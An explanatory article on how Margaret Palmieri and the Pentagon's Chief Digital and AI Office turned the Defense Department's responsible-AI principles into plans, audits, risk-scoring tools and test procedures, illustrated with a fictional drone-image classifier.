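# Margaret Palmieri on putting responsible AI into practice in the Department of Defense

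## The principles, the 2022 plan and Palmieri's job

Margaret "Margie" Palmieri was the first deputy head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads on data and AI for the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025). She was a career Navy official who, before her appointment in March 2022, founded and ran the Navy Digital Warfare Office and then worked for the Vice Chief of Naval Operations and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon names Navy's Palmieri as deputy for new digital and AI office* (2022). She left CDAO in August 2025. She had been its acting head several times, most recently during the transition to the second Trump administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*.

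Palmieri's remarks matter because her office, CDAO, had to put DoD's ethical principles for AI into practice across an organisation far larger than itself. DoD had adopted the principles two years before she arrived and finished a plan for applying them in her first months. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had created CDAO in December 2021 by merging four existing bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and the Advana data analytics programme. In May 2022 Palmieri told a House subcommittee that CDAO had about 250 staff, more than half of them technical (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Much of the early work she described involved sorting out existing documents and responsibilities. A working group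 was reading through more than 40 founding documents that referred to the old bodies or to duties CDAO was taking over, and it had found about 21 other groups with some oversight of the same issues.

### The five principles

In July 2018, DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, for a set of AI principles. The board made its recommendations in October 2019, after a year of public sessions, expert consultations and exercises with DoD staff, and explained them in a long supporting document, *AI Principles*. The secretary adopted five principles on 21 February 2020, with some changes to the wording. Hicks restated the adopted text in a Department of Defense (2021) memorandum, which applies the principles to DoD AI systems "of any scale", in both weapons and office software.

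The first principle, "responsible", means that DoD personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The Associated Press, in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), gave the example of software that scans aerial imagery for targets. A commander who orders its use has to know how it behaves, and its operators need training. The board compared this with consent, which only counts if given knowingly. The board's draft also held people responsible for "outcomes", a word missing from the adopted text. The adopted commitment is therefore narrower in wording, although the law of war applies to DoD's use of AI regardless of the principles.

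"Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. For example, a model trained on past promotion decisions to help a service choose whom to promote may reproduce the preferences in those decisions, so someone has to check for that before the service relies on it. The board avoided the word "fairness" because DoD does not want its fights to be fair. It also regarded some bias as desirable, such as a targeting system's strong bias towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

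A "traceable" system is one that the relevant staff understand and whose methods, data sources and documentation an auditor can inspect. The board suggested a datasheet for each dataset, recording how and when its makers collected the data, which population it covers, how they cleaned and labelled it and what uses it suits. For systems in the field, it suggested logs of who used the system and for what purpose, which would reveal whether people had started using it for jobs its designers never intended.

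For a system to be "reliable", DoD must define its uses explicitly and test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. For example, testing a model on desert imagery does not show that it can find vehicles in forest imagery. The board warned that AI would strain DoD's existing test methods. Traditional tests are insufficient for a system that keeps learning after release, and there may be no known right answer against which to check a predictive tool's output.

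The "governable" principle requires that a system be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that its operators be able to disengage it or switch it off if it goes wrong. The board's examples included limits on the force a system may use, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, and systems that stop or call for a human operator when they leave the conditions they were built for. The board did not recommend that every AI system have a complete off switch. DoD already has weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point, and the board feared that a stricter rule for AI would restrict the department too much.

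Palmieri gave her fullest statement on the five principles at the 2022 hearing, where she summarised each one. Four of her summaries stay close to the adopted text. Traceable methods are ones that "we can audit"; reliability includes knowing "what the AI is good at and what it is not good at"; a governable system is one that DoD can deactivate or take offline. She explained "equitable" more loosely, as minimising "unintended consequences", which is language from the governable principle, whereas the adopted text on "equitable" refers to bias. Nothing suggests that this spoken answer reflected a change of policy, but it is a poor source for what the principle means.

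Outsiders have also questioned the vocabulary. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that only two of DoD's five terms, "responsible" and "traceable", are truly specific to the department. It recommends aligning the other three with definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, so that "governable" would become "safe" and "equitable" would become "managing bias". It also proposes adopting NIST terms missing from DoD's five, such as explainability and accuracy.

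### From six tenets to 64 tasks

The five principles describe a good system but give little detail about who has to do what. Hicks's memorandum of May 2021 was the first step towards settling that. It set six priority areas, or "foundational tenets", for the work DoD calls Responsible AI.

| Tenet | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Structures for oversight and accountability, both across DoD and within each part of it, with clear policies and incentives |
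| Warfighter trust | Training, plus testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from the first design through purchase and use |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI written into the formal statements of what a new system must do |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with universities, industry, other agencies and allies, including on international norms |
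| Workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who can do all this |

Hicks gave the coordinating role to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and ordered a working council of colonels and their civilian equivalents from across the department to write an implementation plan. She wanted the final version within 150 days, by late October 2021, but it took about eight months longer. On 17 May 2022 Jane Pinelis, the centre's chief of AI assurance, told an Atlantic Council audience that the plan was awaiting Hicks's signature, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation* (2022). Palmieri told the House subcommittee the next day that the plan was in its last few weeks of coordination. Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway that June, and CDAO announced it in *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy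 and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). The announcement omits the ecosystem tenet, though the Pathway itself kept all six tenets.

The Pathway consists of 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", arranged by tenet, each with a DoD organisation responsible for it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the work is divided. CDAO provides central guidance, policy and services such as training. The military services, commands and agencies, which DoD calls components, carry out the tasks and find the people, expertise and resources they need. CDAO officials told GAO that they regard this as a "federated" approach. In CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), Staheli, CDAO's first chief of Responsible AI, gave the office an equally modest role, saying its job under the Pathway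 was to "synchronize and coordinate".

The appointment of Responsible AI leads shows how a principle becomes a specific job. Under the first principle, DoD personnel remain responsible for the AI they build and use, which is hard to enforce if nobody in a given command is assigned to oversee this. The governance tenet therefore calls for oversight and accountability within each component as well as at the top, and the matching task is for each component to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead. CDAO then has a named person to deal with on the other lines of effort. CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first tasks to be completed.

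It was also one of the easier tasks, since a component can finish it by naming someone. Others required CDAO to build something first. To inventory DoD's AI, Staheli's team collected data with GameChanger, an application on Advana. The team also worked with the office's contracting specialists on tasks related to buying AI. Palmieri said in November 2023 that DoD had more than 4,000 data systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon initiative shows AI helps leaders decide in a 'data-driven way'* (2023). An office of a few hundred people could not have vetted the AI running on all of them, whatever the Pathway required.

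### Does responsibility slow things down?

Palmieri gave her account of the principles in response to a challenge from Representative Seth Moulton, who asked whether America's adversaries adhere to the same standards. "Not in all cases," she answered. Moulton argued that China and Russia would train AI with little regard for civilian casualties, which would give them "a massive advantage" in a contest of AI against AI. He wanted an international agreement, modelled on the Geneva Convention, that would bind everyone. Palmieri did not dispute that America would be at a disadvantage. She mentioned a defence partnership of 16 nations that shared the interest, and agreed that a broader effort was worth pursuing.

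DoD's official position claims more than her reply does. According to GAO's summary of the Pathway, Responsible AI speeds up adoption because trust overcomes the hesitancy that keeps people from using new systems. An analyst who doesn't know when a tool fails can ignore it, or can rely on it until it fails badly and then ignore it. Tests that establish where the tool works give the analyst a reason to use it there. CDAO's *Responsible AI* page uses the phrase "justified confidence", and the word "justified" is important because misplaced confidence would speed up adoption just as much.

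This is plausible, but the support for it is mostly reasoning. Showing that it is true would require comparing projects that went through this work with similar ones that did not, and DoD's statements of the claim include no such comparison. In December 2022 Staheli was still planning how to measure results. One line of effort was to define performance metrics, and she wanted to know whether the work was having an impact as well as whether people were completing the tasks. The closest thing to evidence from Palmieri is her remark, reported by Nextgov, that DoD's "most successful AI projects" were those in which users could point out right and wrong answers and have the model adjusted. Because she saw many projects, her remark is useful testimony for involving users, but that is only one part of Responsible AI. It provides little evidence on whether the documentation and reviews are worth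 the time they take.

The burden also depends on how much checking a system gets. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed matching assurance, meaning the arguments and evidence that justify confidence in a system, to the stakes. It thought that little or even no assurance might be enough where a failure would threaten nobody's life, well-being or property, but it wanted much more where lives were at risk. On that view, Moulton's objection applies most to weapons, where testing is heaviest and an enemy is most likely to skip it, and hardly at all to the maintenance and office tools that make up much of DoD's AI. The department's priorities have shifted since Palmieri left. GAO reports that its January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and ties Responsible AI to models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

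### Whose work it was

Palmieri did not write the principles or the tenets, which predate her appointment. Staheli led the Pathway to publication, but she had arrived from MIT Lincoln Laboratory only weeks before, so the working council must have done much of the drafting. Pinelis led the work on assurance. John Sherman, CDAO's acting head at the time, told the House subcommittee that Pinelis also ran a separate unit for Responsible AI within the new office. She also said that Responsible AI is "everybody's job in the department". Palmieri was the deputy head of the office where these people worked. When MeriTalk reported her departure, it credited her with "spearheading policy development" but named no policy.

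Palmieri has said little publicly on the subject, and most of it comes from three occasions. The first, the hearing of May 2022, is the best source because it has a full transcript. She submitted no prepared statement, and the only written answer in her name, given jointly with two colleagues, concerns 5G networks on military bases. The second was a public conversation at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on 11 July 2023, according to an event notice from OODA Loop (2023). Breaking Defense's *Does Pentagon need an overarching AI acquisition plan?* (2023) covers her remarks there. The third was an industry conference held by Intel in November 2023, which Nextgov covered. Both articles quote selected sentences and paraphrase the rest, so some of the views attributed to her are reporters' summaries.

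Palmieri described the Pathway twice in almost the same terms. In 2022 she said the department was going to "take those principles and actually put them into implementation action", and Moulton then interrupted her. Eighteen months later she described the plan as a way to "take those principles and actually bring it into our work", then mentioned the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments and records that CDAO was about to make public.

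## Deciding what to require of everyone and what to leave to the components

The Pathway gave CDAO a plan to coordinate but did not settle how far the office should bind the rest of DoD. Palmieri addressed that question in her July 2023 conversation at RAND. The fullest account of her remarks is *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*, from the trade news site GovCIO. She described a range of options, from offering "a core set of tools that we ask people to use" to setting criteria that developers in government or industry "must meet in order to field AI". Between the two she mentioned a checklist, with the words "I hate to say it". She was speaking off the cuff and may have meant the checklist and the criteria as one thing, though they work differently.

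### Tools, checklists and criteria

Suppose an Army command wants to use a model that picks out vehicles in drone footage. If CDAO offers tools, the command can borrow a test harness, software that runs a model on prepared examples and scores the answers, to find out how often the model misses a truck. CDAO pays to build the harness, and the command saves the time of writing its own, provided that the harness suits its footage. *AI/ML Scaffolding and AI Assurance*, by CDAO's chief technology officer, Bill Streilein, lists other tools, such as software that looks for bias in data and "model cards" that record a model's limitations. The weakness is that nobody has to use them, so a command that is in a hurry, or that suspects its model would score badly, can skip the test. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's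 …* (2024) quotes CDAO's description of its Responsible AI Toolkit as voluntary.

A checklist makes the command answer set questions, such as whether the test footage comes from the region where the drones will fly and who can switch the model off. GAO reported in June 2023 that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, wrote worksheets like this after the 2020 principles led many vendors to ask how to align their proposals with them. A checklist takes some staff time on every project, including the harmless ones, and more if someone reviews the answers. It fails when people write whatever gets the form accepted. A "yes" to the question about footage shows little unless somebody looks at the footage, and a list written for image recognition will miss faults specific to a chatbot.

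Criteria would stop the command from fielding its model until, say, it finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in an agreed test. This is the only one of her options that can keep a bad system out of use. It is also the slowest, because someone with the authority to refuse has to choose the measure, set the pass mark and check the test before the command can use the model. The wrong pass mark can keep out useful systems or give commanders false confidence.

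A single pass mark could not serve all of DoD. Craig Martell, Palmieri's superior at the time, told a House subcommittee that each use of AI has its own algorithms, data and measures of success (*How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). NIST officials interviewed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

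### Why Palmieri held back

Palmieri leaned towards a voluntary approach. She said DoD is "so diverse and distributed and so large" that CDAO was trying not to over-centralise, and that "we want innovation to happen at the edge". She meant the organisations that use the technology, as opposed to headquarters, by "the edge". According to Breaking Defense, she then said CDAO had "some best practices" but was not ready for "blanket policy guidance quite yet", which left room for rules later, once CDAO had learned what worked.

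Palmieri was talking about guidance on buying AI. GovCIO quotes her as saying that CDAO was "not far along in providing department AI acquisition guidance" and that she didn't know "if we necessarily need to". Breaking Defense prints the same remark without the word "acquisition", although its opening paragraph makes the subject clear. That quotation alone could suggest that she doubted the need for any department-wide guidance on AI, but the five ethical principles already applied to everyone, and she regularly cited them. Her list of options did go beyond buying, though, and she introduced it by mentioning testing during development, which she called "not entirely acquisition".

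An interview from two weeks earlier helps to explain her reluctance. On 28 June she told Bloomberg Government's Patty Nieberg, in *Inflexible Policy 'Not Going to Do It' for DOD Uptake of AI*, that CDAO was looking for ways to change policies that delay or complicate contracting. She wanted DoD to be able to identify a problem, find a solution, take in feedback and deploy the result "within days". She also described TryAI, which lets a company show DoD a product before either side begins a formal purchase. Palmieri already saw the rules on buying as part of the problem, and adding more would have worked against CDAO's efforts to make contracting faster and simpler.

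DoD's size and variety are a good argument against setting one pass mark for everyone, but a weaker one against requiring a common procedure. DoD could require every project to have a pass mark, test against it and keep the results, while letting the command choose the mark. This would be far less of a burden than central criteria and would leave the components free to experiment. Palmieri does not consider this middle course in her reported remarks.

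Many people at the edge also wanted more direction than she was offering. An Army official told GAO that clear steps for adding AI to a platform or mission would be useful, because commands were buying as they saw fit and had trouble working AI into existing procedures. Marine Corps officials called headquarters-level standards critical. A Navy official came closest to Palmieri's view, saying that CDAO was helpful but that the Navy did not depend on it. The Air Force had written its own guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to fill the gap, and the Space Force was borrowing Air Force material. The guidebook is a fair example of innovation at the edge, but the Air Force also had to spend its own effort on a problem that all the services shared.

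### Scaffolding in place of rules

An office can encourage careful AI development without writing rules by making it the easiest option. CDAO pursued this through "AI scaffolding", one of its five strategic initiatives in 2023. Martell defined it as the environments and tools for developing, testing and assuring AI, and said CDAO would also provide the data, contracting mechanisms and best practices that components need. Streilein's list of possible services includes labelling data, reviewing contract language and preparing data-use agreements. The command with the drone footage could get labelled images, a test harness and a suitable contract through CDAO. If it used them, it would do much of the testing that the principles call for without being ordered to.

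At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September 2024, Palmieri compared AI to electricity, "an enabler of a bunch of different mission areas", according to GovCIO's *DOD AI Deputy* (2024). She said DoD had more than 1,000 AI applications, using about $1.5 billion, and that investing in testing, evaluation, guidelines, and data labelling and sharing would lower the barriers to adopting more.

Palmieri was willing to impose some requirements. "We enforce technical architectures through contract language sometimes," she said. Her example was a plan to buy DoD's data platform separately from the applications that run on it, and to make sure the platform was open so that other suppliers could use the data. A contract clause binds one supplier in one purchase, so DoD can write it without first getting the whole department to agree on a policy. Contract clauses could also support the ethical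 principles, for instance by requiring suppliers to hand over their test results, but in the reported talk Palmieri applied them only to architecture. On responsible use, she cited the principles, the toolkit, the Pathway and a meeting at which the services compared their progress.

Radha Plumb, who was running CDAO by July 2024 according to CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), called the choice between responsible and rapid AI a false one. None of Palmieri's reported remarks goes that far. At Billington she asked of DoD's AI projects, "How do we make sure that they're done responsibly?" Ten months earlier, according to Defense One's *Military leaders are already using AI tools to help make decisions* (2023), she had spoken of "incorporating experimentation and user feedback" into testing. Both remarks present responsibility as work DoD has to do, but neither addresses how long that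 work takes. Her distaste for checklists suggests she thought requirements had drawbacks.

GAO's 2026 review includes a case supporting each side. DoD first paid for Maven, a system that analyses imagery for possible targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries that the project's fast development cycle depended on. They are now writing performance measures into follow-on contracts. The missing requirements made it harder to move quickly, as one would expect from Plumb's argument.

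The Federal Emergency Management Agency had the opposite experience when it bought AI to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have missed key deadlines, so officials used an existing one that did not let them require further testing from the supplier after the award. They had to choose between meeting the deadlines and being able to require that testing. Plumb's claim is therefore too general, because although a check can prevent a later delay, a deadline can still leave no time for it.

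### Three audits

On 29 June 2023, twelve days before Palmieri spoke at RAND, GAO published its call for department-wide guidance on buying AI. GAO used "guidance" to mean policy documents such as directives and instructions, not informal resources such as guidebooks and checklists. DoD had several informal resources for buying AI but no comprehensive guidance. One official told GAO that the creation of CDAO had paused work on the guidance until the new office had a clear plan, and a CDAO official said there was no timeline. GAO warned that DoD risked spending money on AI without consistently dealing with its particular problems, such as rights over data. It recommended that DoD make the guidance a priority, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each follow with their own.

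DoD agreed to all four recommendations, which is in tension with Palmieri's doubt about the need for such guidance. The Pentagon's acquisition office sent GAO the agreement, so that office and CDAO may have held different views. CDAO later told GAO that the AI adoption strategy of November 2023 included some guidance for components, and DoD planned to issue a formal instruction on buying AI by September 2024. GAO lists all four recommendations as open.

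Leaving decisions to the components works only if each knows which decisions are its own, and the DoD Inspector General found that this was not always clear. Hicks had ordered a charter for CDAO by 1 June 2022, but two years later the charter and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across DoD and a shortage of policy staff in another office. CDAO and DoD's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, and both worried that their duties overlapped. More than 60 official documents still formally belonged to the four bodies that CDAO had replaced, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents. CDAO had known of the problem since at least May 2022, when Palmieri told Congress about its review of such documents.

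John Turner, CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, replied in September 2024 without accepting or rejecting the recommendations. He disputed the finding that CDAO had no approved plan to carry out the 2023 strategy. He wrote that the office had already sent implementation guidance to data leaders across DoD, and that the signed strategy gave the office all the authority it needed. Turner dated the guidance to March 2023, eight months before the strategy existed, so GAO's date of March 2024 must be correct. The guidance sets out a yearly review of the strategy and a process for developing performance measures. The Inspector General accepted the guidance and closed the related recommendation, but kept the one on the charter and instruction open.

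Turner conceded that DoD might not be getting the full benefit of AI, and proposed attributing uneven use across components to the department's "organizationally siloed structure." The Inspector General declined to adopt this explanation for lack of evidence. It is still notable because it came from Palmieri's own office, and a year earlier she had cited DoD's dispersed structure as a reason for central restraint.

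CDAO issued its charter in November 2024. A companion directive defining the components' roles was still unpublished in August 2025, the month Palmieri left. DoD reorganised CDAO that month and ordered an update to the charter. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish both documents by April 2027, almost five years after Hicks's original deadline for the charter.

GAO's 2026 review bears most directly on Palmieri's preference for best practices, which depend on someone recording what happened. In 2023 CDAO officials had planned to publish lessons about buying AI through Tradewind, the office's marketplace for AI suppliers, but GAO found that, as of September 2025, no DoD policy required officials to collect such lessons systematically. Maven's staff, for example, had learned to award small contracts to several suppliers and test their products before committing to a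 larger purchase. The Army had turned down a proposal for targeting software in a new combat vehicle because the licences would have cost about $300,000 a year for each vehicle, or more than $500 million a year in total. Both lessons would be useful to another service negotiating with a supplier, but officials at every agency GAO reviewed said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

DoD agreed to GAO's recommendation that it require officials to collect these lessons and submit them to a government-wide repository. This is a light central rule, since it leaves components free to decide what to buy and how to test it. Under the Pathway, CDAO was also supposed to work with two other Pentagon offices to build an Acquisition Toolkit, with standard wording for solicitations, criteria for evaluating systems, and contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. Components could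 have built on it without waiting for formal policy. The toolkit was reportedly still in development in September 2025, more than three years after Hicks signed the Pathway.

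## Testing a system, training its users and recording the evidence

While the Acquisition Toolkit was still in development, components could use CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a website of questions, templates and software that the office made public in November 2023. It is meant to give commanders and operators justified confidence in a system. Elliott (2022), CDAO's head of testing at the time, summarized the idea in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". A test score is evidence, and the argument is the set of reasons why, for example, a score on last summer's images supports using the model in snow. An assurance case sets out both in writing, and Johnson, DoD's chief of Responsible AI, describes the toolkit in *Operationalizing AI Assurance* as a way to document one.

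The invented Army command with the drone footage illustrates the work. Suppose its model is an image classifier that sorts still pictures into those with a vehicle and those without, and an analyst checks every picture it flags. The classifier and its performance figures are also fictional.

The toolkit's main assessment, SHIELD, would take the command through six steps. The fourth step is called "Evaluate Progress" on the toolkit's background page but "Evaluate Status" in CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*.

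| SHIELD step | What a project does | What the command would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Set Foundations | Identifies the law, policy, ethical issues and risks that apply | A statement of permitted uses and a first list of concerns |
| Hone Operationalizations | Turns those concerns into things it can measure | Chosen measures and pass marks |
| Improve & Innovate | Reduces the risks and looks for gains beyond the minimum | A model retrained on, say, more winter images |
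| Evaluate Progress | Measures the system against its requirements and baselines | Test results |
| Log for Traceability | Checks the documentation and shares lessons | Complete records of the data, model and tests |
| Detect via Continuous Monitoring | Watches for falling performance and for useful new technology | A schedule of checks in the field |

CDAO marks some of the questions as "gates", which a project should settle before it moves to the next stage. The project's own staff decide what counts as passing. A shorter version contains only the gates, which helps because existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, as Johnson and Hanna (2024) acknowledge in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*.

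### Defining the use and its risks

The command first has to write down what the classifier is for. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists questions for this stage about the place of AI in the mission, the limits of its intended use and how much direct human control it needs. The command might answer that the classifier finds trucks and armoured vehicles in daylight, that it directs an analyst's attention, and that nobody may use it to select targets. The testers can then work within those limits.

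CDAO also asks projects what AI would achieve that another tool could not. At Intel's conference in November 2023, Palmieri said that when people ask for AI, "just basic analytics can bring a huge value", according to Defense One. If every vehicle in the area has to use one of two roads, counters beside the roads might be enough. This question comes in the third of the toolkit's seven stages, after the work on requirements and risks. Asking it first would spare some projects that work.

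The command then writes "statements of concern", each describing one risk or opportunity, its likelihood and its impact in a sentence or two. One of CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* is that users will reuse and adapt a system. The suggested response is to appoint people to monitor its uses and assess each adaptation. The command might write that analysts will use the classifier on nighttime images although it was trained on daytime ones.

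CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* offers a way to score such concerns. The command sorts them into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. It deals with risks from data first, because bad data undermines everything built on it, and then with those from infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model. Assessors place each risk in one of four bands of likelihood (up to about 20%, 21 to 50%, 51 to 80%, or above 80%). They also rate its consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme, after agreeing what those words mean.

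In CDAO's example, a likely risk with an extreme consequence scores 12. A safeguard that makes the risk very unlikely lowers the score to 4. The command could lower the risk of night use this way by having the software reject dark images. If another system relies on the classifier, it takes on part of the classifier's risk. For example, with a dependence of 30%, a social risk total of 7 for the classifier adds 2.1 to the other system's total.

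CDAO lets the decision maker set the acceptable scores. One example rule requires every risk to score below 6, every heading to total below 30, and no risk of harm to people or the environment. A project that exceeds its limits should refer the decision on whether to field the system to a higher level, though CDAO says the guide's questions are not go/no-go criteria.

The scores are better for starting a discussion than for measuring danger. The lowest likelihood band includes both a 0.1% chance and a 20% chance, so an extreme consequence scores 4 in either case. Totals also depend on how finely a team divides its concerns, since three entries about poor light add more points than a single entry.

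### How many images are enough

Suppose the drone takes 10,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a vehicle, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of each kind. It finds 99 of the 100 vehicles, but it also flags 99 of the 9,900 empty pictures. Its recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, is 99%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 50%, so the analyst would find no vehicle in half the flagged pictures, even though the classifier is right about 99% of all the pictures.

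The right balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on the mission. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-attack detector. If its developers are rewarded only for catching attacks, they may produce one with so many false alarms that nobody can use it. The guidebook therefore tells testers to check with warfighters how much each kind of error matters. Even then, the first metrics they choose may be wrong. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* lists "your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics" among its lessons from past projects.

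Suppose the command wants to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting *n* independent trials right in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. For 299 trials this is about 0.0495, just under 5%, so the command needs 299 trials without an error.

If it wants to allow one error, it needs 473 trials, because the chance of seeing no more than one error at a true rate of 1% is then:

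0.99^473 + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 ≈ 0.0498

It has to choose between these plans before it starts. If it runs 299 trials, sees one error and only then extends the test to 473, a classifier with a 1% error rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing.

These figures apply to one set of conditions. If the drone will fly over desert, forest, snow and towns, the command needs 4 × 299 = 1,196 trials without an error to have the same assurance for each. Splitting 299 pictures among the four would leave about 75 for snow, and 75 correct answers would show only that the error rate over snow is below about 4%. Testing separately for missed vehicles and false alarms doubles the total to 2,392.

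A good classifier can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, it has only about a 30% chance of getting through 1,196 trials without a mistake. A sensible test plan allows for a few errors, which requires more pictures.

Collecting and labelling the pictures takes much longer than running them through a test harness, which may take minutes. A hundred frames of the same parked truck also amount to far fewer than a hundred independent trials. If each trial needed its own flight and the drone made ten flights a day, 1,196 trials would take four months. The guidebook describes setting aside 10 to 30% of a dataset for testing, so the command would need about 4,000 to 12,000 pictures in total to have 1,196 for testing.

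Palmieri's hope of deploying solutions "within days" is therefore realistic only if someone has already built a suitable test set or the stakes permit a lower standard. Showing that an error rate is below 5% takes 59 error-free trials, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. This difference is a practical reason to match testing to the stakes. The need for large test sets is also a good argument for CDAO's shared services, since several commands could use the same pictures.

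The calculation also assumes that the test pictures resemble those the drone will take. Elliott warned that DoD can test only a fraction of the situations an AI system may meet, and that generalising from the results is difficult. A small change in a picture can cause a large change in a model's answer, so the DoD guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately, with testers searching for failures. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) adds that security tests should include attacks on the AI component itself. For instance, an enemy might paint a truck in a pattern that hides it from the model.

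The command is better placed than most because CDAO built its first shared testing tools for image classification and object detection. The tools include software that alters images realistically to see whether the model still works, and software that looks for wrong labels in the test data.

### Training the analysts

Palmieri said at RAND in July 2023 that DoD trains the users of every operational system and that AI "is going to be no different", according to Breaking Defense. She said that to train people, "you have to know what it's good at and what it's not good at". She wanted others to plan for the training and did not expect CDAO to run it centrally.

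On this view, training depends on the test results. If the classifier often misses trucks under trees, the analysts should see those pictures and practise searching them without the classifier's help. CDAO asks projects to teach users about a system's limits, its errors and how to report them, and then to check whether the training worked. The guidebook adds that testers should judge this on "representative warfighters", not on engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews.

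The aim is for analysts to rely on the classifier as much as its performance deserves. Elliott writes that too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. The command could give analysts a mixture of correct and incorrect answers from the classifier and count how often they accept each kind. An analyst who accepts 95% of both kinds is accepting answers almost regardless of whether they are correct. A questionnaire about trust might miss this, since that analyst could report being very satisfied.

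### Records, monitoring and updates

Others can use the command's evidence only if they can tell what it refers to. The guidebook recommends a model card and a data card, and the data card is much like the datasheet that the Defense Innovation Board suggested. CDAO also asks about a traceability matrix, a table that links each version of a model to its test results. Without one, an auditor could find an excellent score and not know that it belonged to a version the command had replaced.

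Once the classifier is in service, CDAO asks for continuous monitoring of its performance, changes in its surroundings, and users' errors and loss of skill. The command also needs a procedure for switching the classifier off or restoring an earlier version, and a plan for retiring it.

Monitoring is hard because analysts look only at flagged pictures, so they will notice false alarms but not missed vehicles. In the example above, the classifier leaves 9,802 pictures unflagged and only one of them contains a vehicle, so checking a few hundred at random would probably find nothing. A more efficient check would be to drive known vehicles under the drone from time to time and count how many the classifier finds.

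Palmieri prefers to adjust models in response to users' corrections, and said in November 2023 that "the users have to constantly be involved". Their corrections should improve the classifier, but each adjustment produces a model that nobody has tested. Retesting with the old pictures can still reveal whether the update has broken something, but if developers trained the new version on pictures the old one got wrong, those pictures no longer provide an independent test. A command that updated its model every month and repeated the full test with new pictures each time would need 14,352 pictures a year.

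The Department of Defense guidebook calls for test teams and equipment to remain available after fielding, and says that a changed model and its data may need to be validated again. For autonomous weapons, a substantial change to the algorithms or the mission can require a new review by senior officials. The command could reduce the work of retesting by grouping its updates and keeping some pictures back from the developers for testing. It would then wait longer for each improvement, which is a serious drawback if analysts are reporting the same mistake every day.

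### Generative AI

The classifier is relatively easy to test because each picture either contains a vehicle or does not. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, often has no single correct output. At RAND, Palmieri called generative AI's tendency to present false statements as fact, known as hallucination, a "huge problem" for DoD. She said people were paying too little attention to it and that CDAO wanted to work with industry on such flaws and "not just hand-wave them away", according to GovCIO.

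CDAO was then trying out generative models in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series it had recently relaunched, and had examined five models in the latest round. Palmieri said the office wanted to learn how they worked, whether it could train or tune them on DoD data, how users interacted with them and what it should measure. Her next remark evidently meant that good measures for evaluating generative AI did not exist yet, although GovCIO's quotation of it seems to lack a "not". Neither GovCIO nor Breaking Defense reported how the five models performed.

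Without measures, people cannot count the errors that the trial calculation needs. Before testing a model that summarises intelligence reports, a command has to decide whether one false sentence makes the whole page an error and whether leaving out an important fact counts as one. Reviewers then have to apply those rules consistently. In early 2025 the guidebook still described generative AI testing as in its infancy and left most of the subject to a later edition. CDAO advises evaluating the person and the model together, since a false statement does less harm if the reader reliably catches it.

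In August 2023 DoD set up Task Force Lima to study uses of generative AI. Palmieri said that by November it had collected more than 180 possible uses. That is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how many of those uses were safe or worthwhile. Each use would also need its own definition of an error.

### Who decides what trustworthy means

An engineer may trust the classifier because its error rate is low, while a lawyer may trust it because its records are complete. The analyst may care more about whether it saves time before a patrol leaves. If only the engineer and the lawyer set the requirements, the classifier could pass every test and still go unused. CSET similarly argues that standard terms for Responsible AI need input from all the communities involved, inside and outside DoD.

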